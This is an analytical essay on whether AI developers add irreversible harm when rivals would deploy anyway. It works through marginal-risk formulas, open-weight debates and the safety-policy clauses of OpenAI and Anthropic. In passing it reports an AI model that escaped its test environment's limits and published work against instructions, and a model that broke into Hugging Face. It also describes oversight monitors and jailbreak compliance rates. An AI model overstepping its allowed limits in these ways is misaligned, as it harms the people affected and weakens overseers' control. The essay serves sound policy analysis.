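# Does a careful AI developer add lasting harm if rivals would deploy anyway?

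## Early releases, lasting harm and the comparison with rivals

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in stages, each usually more capable than the last, so that developers and the wider public can find and correct failures while the damage is still limited. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has publicly adopted this strategy. Critics object that limited damage can still be permanent. One reply is that rival companies would release similar systems anyway, so a careful developer adds little permanent harm by going ahead. How far this reply succeeds depends partly on how AI companies compete and partly on whether a firm is morally responsible for harm that others would have caused in its place.

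### Release early, fail small, correct

In 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared malicious use. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls that worry misplaced in hindsight and credits the episode with the discovery of iterative deployment. The change of mind reflects a different view of how AI progresses. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once pictured advanced AI arriving in a single jump, and the only way to rehearse for that was to treat the weak systems of the day with outsized caution. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, each offering lessons about the next.

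The argument for early release has three steps. First, a developer releases a system early because ordinary use reveals failures that laboratory tests miss. Second, the failures stay small because the systems are still fairly weak. Third, the developer repairs the fault, lawmakers and users adjust, and the next system starts from a better position.

OpenAI has offered some evidence for the first step. After two years of giving outside programmers access to its language models, it reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The second step is central to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which proposed deploying less powerful versions of the technology to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". People could then work out what they want from AI while the stakes are relatively low.

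In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and promised to change its plans significantly if it did. Altman adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that fits the argument well. The company tried out, internally and under monitoring, a model that works alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed, including getting around the limits of its test environment. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. It then restored limited access. In a replay of some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably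 more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low in severity. This is the company's own account, and the replay was small, but the failure it describes was recoverable because OpenAI could stop the system.

One effect of the episode was not reversed. During an evaluation, the model posted a new training technique to a public code repository, although it had been told to report the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several participants in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. The technique was harmless and the contest probably gained from it. If the post had contained instructions for something dangerous, people would likewise have read them before OpenAI closed it.

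### Failures that are small and permanent

Critics point to a gap between the second and third steps of the argument, because correcting a system changes its later behavior but does not undo what it has already done. They are concerned about lasting harm, also called irreversible harm, which nobody can realistically undo, though it falls far short of catastrophe.

The usual vocabulary of AI risk makes it easy to overlook permanent harm to a few people. Kasirzadeh (2024) observes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that writers tend to sort risks by scope and severity, separating limited, recoverable harms from those that are irreversible and catastrophic for civilisation. Harm that is permanent but limited to a few people has no obvious place in that scheme. Kasirzadeh also argues that many smaller disruptions could together weaken society until it collapses, but the objection to iterative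 deployment holds even if no collapse follows.

Death is the clearest example of lasting harm. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list harmful health advice and assistance with suicide attempts among the accidents that AI models may cause. A developer that learns of a death from such an accident can retrain its model within weeks or months, which may make later users safer but does not help the person who died.

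A second kind of lasting harm comes from private material in circulation. Kasirzadeh counts the disclosure of sensitive personal data among the established social risks of AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that grew out of a summit of governments, adds sexual images that people make of others without their consent. According to the report, it is well documented that this harm occurs, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain scarce. A website may delete an image, and a developer may block the request that produced it, but neither can delete the copies that strangers have saved.

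The evidence on dangerous know-how is different because the most serious harms are ones that people fear may happen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a model disclosed a workable method and someone published it, the method would remain public even if the developer fixed its safeguards the same day.

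### Open weights

The fourth kind of lasting harm, and the one critics of early release cite most often, is the publication of a capable model. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A closed developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, while an open-weight developer puts them on the internet for anyone to download. Several other arrangements fall between full secrecy and full openness. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code.

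The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from everyone at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company's conclusion that it had to disable both models for all its customers in order to comply. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, gives the same account in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation*. He writes that officials believed users had partly defeated Fable 5's safeguards, and that the company denied it. Whoever was right about the danger, the company was able to withdraw the models, but not anything that customers had already made with them.

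An order to withdraw a model cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual users. A determined user can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can install a fix for everyone, but the developer of an open model can only offer an update and hope that people adopt it. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes weight releases as irreversible and recommends weighing their benefits and drawbacks case by case rather than committing to always publish.

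People who favour open weights accept that a published model cannot be recalled. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. They note that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. If a published model turns out to be too dangerous, the rest of society can only strengthen its defences. They therefore recommend delaying the release of the weights. With GLM-5.3, for instance, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through an interface followed, and the weights came out last.

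Tse and colleagues also describe the benefits a developer gives up by keeping its weights closed. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that no interface permits, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups with little money can adapt a system they could never have afforded to train. Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Someone may also steal closed weights, although as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft.

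Lasting harms also differ in how they grow. Making a dangerous capability freely available is a once-only harm, because whoever publishes it first does all the damage. Deaths after bad medical advice are an accumulating harm, because each additional user of a faulty system is another person it may injure. Harm from intimate images also accumulates with each new victim, although the first upload may be decisive for that victim.

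### Absolute and marginal risk

To say how much harm a release adds, one needs something to compare it with. Absolute risk is the whole amount of risk. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

Marginal risk is measured against whatever baseline the evaluator chooses, and it can be negative if the release makes the world safer. Williams and colleagues consider it a sensible measure in general, and usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good figures for their absolute probability, but an evaluator may still be able to tell that one situation is more dangerous than another. Other industries also compare risks this way. For example, a principle of European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

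In AI, the idea of marginal risk has most influenced the debate about open weights. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by how much risk it adds relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Evaluators still have to choose which baseline to use, and Williams and colleagues give four examples.

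| Baseline | What the evaluator compares | What a small difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | The model's results on a task with those of people | The model offers little that a person could not do |
| An earlier date | The new model with those available in, say, 2023 | Risk has moved little since then |
| The developer's previous model | The new release with the one before it | The upgrade itself adds little |
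| A competitor's model | The new release with a system that a rival offers | Users could get much the same from the rival |

A release can look alarming against one of these baselines and trivial against another. A model that helps far more with a dangerous task than anything available in 2023 may help no more than a competitor's current model. A developer that knows this may ask what its own costly safeguards achieve when a rival offers an equally capable system without them. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive, but they note that the competitor baseline is unusual outside AI. They remark that an aviation company would hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

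### Total and marginal irreversibility

The dispute about iterative deployment turns on the same distinction, applied to lasting harm. The critic points to total irreversibility, which is all the lasting harm that AI deployment by every developer causes together. The defender answers with marginal irreversibility, the lasting harm that occurs if one developer deploys minus the lasting harm that occurs if it does not. (The step from a low marginal figure to a defence of the careful developer needs premises of its own.)

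Suppose that in a given year the AI systems of all developers cause 1,000 cases of lasting harm, 200 of which involve the systems of one careful company. If that company had held back, most of its users would have gone to its rivals, many of them would have suffered the same harm there, and there would have been 990 cases. Total irreversibility is then 1,000, and the company's marginal irreversibility is 10. A critic who calls the lasting harm from AI large and a defender who calls this company's addition small can agree on all these figures, because the critic is talking about the total and the defender about the marginal amount.

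The figure of 200 matches neither definition. It counts the people harmed by the company's own product, but 190 of those cases would have happened anyway, to the same people or to others. Arithmetic cannot settle whether the company is responsible for 200 cases or 10. The figure of 990 is difficult for a more practical reason. Investigators could in principle count the cases behind the other figures, but this one is for a hypothetical year in which the company did not release its systems, so anyone who relies on it has to estimate what the company's customers and rivals would have done.

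## The argument that a careful developer adds little lasting harm

Defenders who point to rivals concede a good deal to the critic. They accept that some early failures are permanent and that next month's safeguards will not repair them. They deny that restraint by one careful company would have spared the victims. Set out in steps, their reply runs as follows:

1. If the careful developer holds its system back, rivals will offer most of the same people a system of similar ability.
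2. The rivals' systems will cause the same kinds of lasting harm, at least as often and at about the same time.
3. The careful developer's decision does not change what the rivals do.
4. Therefore the developer's marginal irreversibility is small, and it may even be negative.
5. When a developer decides whether to deploy, the lasting harm that counts against deploying is the harm its decision adds.
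6. Therefore lasting harm gives the careful developer little reason to hold back.

Steps 1 to 3 are forecasts about companies and their customers. Step 4 follows only roughly from them, because the size of the added harm depends on how many rivals there are, how dangerous their systems are and how many customers would switch. Step 5 is a moral claim, which a critic could reject while accepting every forecast.

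### What its defenders say

Anthropic states the central idea in its safety policy, writing that from society's perspective "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", meaning the risk from all developers together. The company argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The passage concerns catastrophic risk and pauses in development, but a defender of the argument can easily extend the reasoning to smaller harms, such as a death after bad medical advice, which is equally permanent whichever company's model gave the advice.

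Supporters of open weights make a similar case about people who intend harm. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay that takes neither side, sums up their view in the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They argue that bad actors will get open-weight models even if the models are banned, so a ban would mainly keep them from everyone else.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers signed by 25 organisations, makes a similar argument. It accepts that a developer loses control of published weights but opposes prohibiting their publication, because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models to detect and answer the attacks. It also warns that premature restrictions could push innovation abroad. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, support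 later grew to nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

There is at least one real case of this defensive use. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The site's staff asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The case shows that withholding weights can reduce security as well as convenience, though one case cannot show how often published weights help defenders compared with attackers.

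The same reasoning is sometimes used outside AI. Williams and colleagues give an example from biosecurity research: one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several others already do. Work on a new pathogen is harder to accept because the risk is new. They point out that those laboratories, unlike AI companies, are strictly regulated.

### Where the method comes from

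This argument measures harm by marginal risk, a concept taken from the debate over open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on the subject, records that an early policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned that advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls marginal risk a central concept in many analyses and credits Kapoor and colleagues with it.

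Their procedure for assessing deliberate misuse has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, then asks how large the risk is without open models and what defences society already has. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties in the analysis.

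Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but on its own it cannot show that open models have increased the risk to society. It also cannot show that the added risk is low, so a defender who cites the lack of evidence as proof of safety claims more than they did.

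They also applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They made that judgment in February 2024 and expected the risk to change as models improved. By August 2026, *Open Questions On Open Weights* described AI systems as very good at hacking, and perhaps superhuman.

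The other case was sexual imagery of people who have not consented to it. This harm was already common. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still found that open models added considerable risk. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the adapted model, people with no expertise could use it. A new release can therefore greatly increase a harm that is already widespread.

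This method doesn't fully support the defender's reply, in two respects, the first of which is the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. The defender uses a post-AI baseline and adds systems that rivals have not yet released but probably will. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, but these are forecasts, and nobody can test them the way they can test a model already on the market.

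The other is that the defender treats a small estimate of marginal risk as nearly enough to settle whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to that decision. It cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, it leaves out what is lost by not releasing, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Harm that happens once

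How much lasting harm a careful developer adds depends on whether the harm happens once or accumulates. A harm happens once when, for example, a model discloses a workable method for making a weapon and someone publishes it.

Let r be the probability that the careful developer causes this harm if it deploys. Suppose there are n rivals, each of which will cause the same harm with probability q, independently of the others and of the developer. The probability that a given rival does not cause it is 1 − q, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − q)ⁿ. That gives:

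probability of harm if the developer holds back = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

probability of harm if the developer deploys = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)ⁿ

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the developer's marginal contribution:

marginal probability = r(1 − q)ⁿ

In words, the developer's decision makes a difference only if its own system causes the harm and every rival avoids causing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the careful developer has a 5 percent chance of causing the harm and each of four rivals has a 20 percent chance, so that r = 0.05, q = 0.2 and n = 4. The probability that all four rivals avoid the harm is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The probability of harm is therefore about 0.59 if the developer holds back and about 0.61 if it deploys. Deploying adds about 0.02 to the probability of harm, which is less than half of the developer's own 0.05.

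Changing only the number of rivals shows how the reply works:

| Number of rivals | Probability of harm if the developer holds back | Probability of harm if it deploys | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

The developer is equally careful in every row, and its contribution shrinks because the world around it becomes more dangerous. A defender of the argument will accept this, since a company cannot protect people from something that its rivals are nearly certain to do. A critic may still question whether 0.02 is small. It is small compared with 0.61, but it is also a one-in-fifty chance of causing permanent harm that would not otherwise have happened, which is a lot if the harm is serious enough.

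If a rival has already caused the harm, q is 1 for that rival and the marginal probability falls to zero. Tse and colleagues rely on a similar case when they write that an open model adds minimal net risk if it replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The reply is strongest here because it compares the new model with models people can already use, which doesn't require guessing what rivals intend.

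OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a malicious user might after downloading it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests where players break into a system to find hidden text.

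The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models matters more to the reply than the comparison with o3, because OpenAI could still withdraw o3, while the other open-weight models could no longer be recalled. Even so, a slight increase in biological capability is still an increase, and the developer that wanted to release the model also judged that increase acceptable.

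### Harm that grows with use

Accumulating harm needs a different calculation, because a rival's first victim does not make the next one any less of a loss.

Let N be the number of people who use the careful developer's system in a year, and h the number of cases of lasting harm per user. If the developer deploys, its system causes N × h cases. If it holds back, a share s of those people use a rival's system instead, which causes k cases per user, and the rest use no AI system. The rival then causes s × N × k cases among them. The developer's marginal irreversibility is the difference:

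marginal irreversibility = N(h − s·k)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the developer has 10 million users, that its system causes one case of lasting harm per million users and the rival's causes three, and that 60 percent of the developer's users would go to the rival if it held back. Deploying would cause 10 cases, while holding back would send 6 million people to the rival and lead to 18. The marginal figure is 10 − 18 = −8, so the careful release prevents eight cases.

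This is the strongest form of the reply. In the once-only calculation, the developer can at best add no lasting harm, but here it can make the world safer by deploying, and holding back would allow more people to be permanently harmed. The critic can still point to the ten people harmed by the developer's own system, some of whom might have been safe if it had never been released. The defender answers that eighteen other people would have been harmed instead.

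The result turns negative once enough users would otherwise go to the rival. The break-even share is:

s = h/k

In the example, deploying reduces lasting harm if more than a third of the developer's users would switch to the rival if the developer didn't deploy, and increases it if fewer would. If 20 percent would switch, for instance, the rival would have caused 6 cases, and deploying adds 4 to that total.

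A developer must therefore be more careful than its rivals for deployment to prevent harm. If h and k are equal, the break-even share is 1, so deployment adds harm unless every one of the developer's users would have switched, and even then it only breaks even. If the developer in the example relaxed its safeguards until its system was as harmful as the rival's, it would cause 30 cases instead of 10. On net, it would then add 12 cases instead of preventing 8. A company cannot consistently defend its release as the safer alternative and then use a rival's poor safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

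Some evidence suggests that k exceeds h for certain pairs of companies. Manhattan Institute reports that in 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek using common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. Publishing the weights does not by itself explain such weaknesses. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, did at least as well as every DeepSeek model on a separate measure, resistance to outsiders hijacking the model while it carries out a task.

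Those percentages measure how a model responds to someone trying to defeat its safeguards, but most people who receive bad medical advice have asked an ordinary question. It would therefore be a mistake to put the percentages straight into the formula, which would give a break-even share of only about 9 percent. The test gives a reason to think that some rivals are more dangerous, but it doesn't measure how many more people they harm permanently.

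The figure for k also has to reflect where the users would go. If half of those who switched in the example chose a rival as careful as the developer, with one case per million users, and half chose the more dangerous one, the average would be two cases per million. The developer would then prevent 2 cases rather than 8.

The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to release open-weight models regularly so that people choose them over Chinese ones. If the new models mainly attract people who already use Chinese models, s is close to 1 and the formula favours the release as long as the American models are safer. The case is weaker if they mainly attract people who would not otherwise have used an open-weight model, because s is then lower. Similarly, a careful company with any popular product may prevent harm by winning customers from a careless one, but if it grows by bringing AI to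 new people, fewer of the harms it causes are offset by harms a rival would have caused.

The calculation so far treats people who use no AI system as safe, which somewhat understates the defender's case. Some of them will follow bad advice from a website, or get no advice when they need it. If u is the rate of lasting harm among them, the developer's marginal irreversibility becomes N(h − s·k − (1 − s)u), which is lower than before. To make this adjustment, the defender needs evidence about what people do without AI as well as what they do with a rival's product.

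### What the calculations assume

Both formulas apply only if rivals act independently of the careful developer, so that q and k are the same whether or not it deploys. If its release led rivals to launch earlier or test less, the extra harm would count as part of the careful developer's marginal harm, but neither formula includes it.

The once-only formula also assumes that failures are statistically independent, meaning that one company's failure does not make another's more likely. Real AI systems work in similar ways, so they may well share weaknesses, which helps the defender. If every failure of the careful developer's system came from a weakness that at least one rival's system shared and that someone would exploit there too, the developer would add no harm, because the rival's system would cause it anyway. The defender therefore needs rivals' decisions to be unrelated to the developer's,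 but does not need their failures to be.

The argument also assumes that the harms are equivalent. Two disclosures about a weapon may look like the same once-only harm, but if the first leaves out a step and the second supplies it, the second adds a great deal of harm. In the accumulating case, k accounts for how often a rival causes harm compared with the developer, but not for how severe each harm is, so a death counts the same as a leaked medical record.

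Finally, the rival's harm has to come at about the same time. Suppose that in the example the careful developer launches at the start of the year and the rival has no comparable system until July. For the first six months, people could not have used the rival's system instead of the developer's. The developer still causes 10 cases over the year, but the rival would have caused only 9, all in the second half, so the developer now adds one case instead of preventing eight.

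A gap of that length is realistic. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A delay may not reduce the number of victims of a one-time harm as directly, but it gives people more time to prepare. A software company that learns of a flaw in January can fix it before a rival's model makes it easy to exploit in July.

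### Defending a company and defending a strategy

If all of these assumptions hold, one careful company adds little lasting harm by deploying, or even prevents some. Anyone who accepts step 5 would then have to agree that lasting harm is a weak reason for that company to hold back. However, the critic objected to iterative deployment as a strategy, and the reply does not answer that objection. In the once-only example, the defender relies on permanent harm already being likely without the careful developer.

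The two questions also call for different comparisons. To judge one company's choice, the defender holds the four rivals' behavior fixed and changes only the careful developer's, which raises the probability of harm by 0.02, from 0.59 to 0.61. To judge deployment as a general practice, we have to change what all five companies do. If they all held back, and nobody else could cause the harm, the probability would fall from 0.61 to zero. Getting all five to hold back may be impossible, which would be a reason to resign ourselves to the risk but would not make the practice safe.

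The reply also does not favour iterative deployment over other ways of releasing AI. Once a rival has made a dangerous capability freely available, a company that publishes it again adds no further harm, whether it releases it in stages or all at once. Staged release might lower r or h by revealing faults early, which would be a real advantage. But supporters of iterative deployment already claimed that advantage, and they would still need to support it with evidence about what companies learn from deployment and how quickly they act on it.

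Industries with a longer history of managing danger usually assess total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many AI organisations instead rely increasingly on marginal risk, and they have no common baseline for it.

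An argument for the strategy itself would have to say what society gets in return for its permanent losses. *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes such an argument, though about laws on open weights rather than a single company's release plans. Its author thinks the public resists paying for precautions before a disaster and demands drastic action after one. Criminals might use open models for very costly hacks, or for an anthrax attack that kills two people instead of one, and governments would then ban such models long before anyone could use them to kill on a large scale. On this view, early, limited harms lead to restrictions that prevent much greater ones, whatever any particular rival does. The author admits that accepting such losses sounds callous, and that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack comes in time to serve as a warning.

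## How AI companies have written the argument into their safety policies

Several AI companies let a rival's conduct affect the safeguards they require of themselves. These rules are in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability calls for. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

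These policies mostly concern how strong a system's safeguards must be, since a company applying its safety framework usually wants to release the system. The calculations above instead compared releasing a system with holding it back.

Strong safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models takes roughly 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks they examined gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards, but they suspect it matters. They add that strong safeguards can pay for themselves, for instance by attracting customers who want a company they can trust.

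### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two levels of capability in each. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

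The exception is in a short section on marginal risk. OpenAI recognises that another developer might build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. This could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions achieve. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
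- It judges that lowering its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The rival must already have acted, so OpenAI cannot rely on a forecast of what rivals will release. But the wording also covers a rival that has built a dangerous system without releasing it. The public cannot switch to an unreleased system, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI could add a good deal of risk in that case. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, though OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

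OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. This sets a minimum, but if the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could meet it with only slightly more. The exception also applies to only one area at a time, so a rival's poor protection against cyberattacks would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

Rivals' models also matter at another point in the framework, where these conditions don't apply. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for each covered deployment are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the group should give this. A rival's carelessness could therefore make the group more willing to approve a set of safeguards, without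 OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal such a judgment.

However, a rival's release cannot make OpenAI's own model count as less dangerous. To decide whether a model has reached the High level in biology, OpenAI asks how much it would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before modern AI. OpenAI may still take the AI now available into account when it sets safeguards.

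### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web adds that outside organisations will help with the revision.

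On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to make a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing certain kinds of training. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. It does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by late November, so the April 2025 wording is the latest known version of the clause. OpenAI has not made clear whether it will keep the clause.

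OpenAI's public decisions during 2026, by contrast, show that it will sometimes accept delay in a competitive market. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival released a Critical system without safeguards, because the Hugging Face breach that led to many of the changes was OpenAI's own failure.

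### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in 2023, made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues quote its example of a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened. If AI would help to stop that actor, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. The justification was defence and did not depend on Anthropic's own contribution to the danger being small.

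Anthropic adopted a broader clause in October 2024 and kept it in the May 2025 revision. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. It promised that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

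This clause applied the argument about marginal harm to catastrophes in almost its pure form. It was looser than the exception OpenAI adopted six months later, because it allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast and did not require Anthropic to remain more careful than the rival.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the basic commitment as well as the exception. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took care, but no one can bring that about alone and each is put at a disadvantage by its own restraint.

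Anthropic now separates what it promises to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ widely in places. If an AI system could help a well-funded team create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the system's developer make a strong argument that even such a team is unlikely to misuse the model or steal its weights. That would probably require security at roughly SL4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. In the same situation, Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, extend them to more uses of the model, and work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most likely threats.

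Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for less advanced weapons and for sabotage by AI systems, though it gives no guarantee. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. Under the 2024 clause, a careless competitor could release Anthropic from a strict promise. In version 3, Anthropic no longer promises unilaterally to meet the strict standard, so the lower standard applies even if no rival has done anything.

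### The case for version 3 and the case against

Anthropic's defence is partly that one company's pause could leave the least careful developers in front. Another part is its hope that published goals will push its staff to do difficult safety work that commercial priorities might otherwise crowd out. The company now sets out goals it considers ambitious but achievable in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it will publicly grade its own progress. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments, although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company has missed it.

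This argument has some merit, because a company may quietly reinterpret a promise that is too hard to keep, whereas outsiders can check a modest published goal. Anthropic also openly acknowledges the gap between its plans and what it thinks safety would take, and readers can compare the two columns of the policy's table.

But publishing a goal and grading it afterwards does not stop a release. Under the earlier commitment, inadequate safeguards were reason enough for Anthropic to wait. Now the company may decide that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make that decision, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

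A collective action problem can also have more than one remedy. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if independent third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. This could happen through national regulation, harmonised between countries, or for now through voluntary standards and auditors.

OpenAI has since moved towards a similar view. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that developers show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They argue that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones. If the proposal succeeded, companies would have much less use for clauses that let them weaken their own safeguards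 when a rival's are weak.

### When Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, explaining whether and why it thinks their benefits justify their risks. The company may support its case with marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

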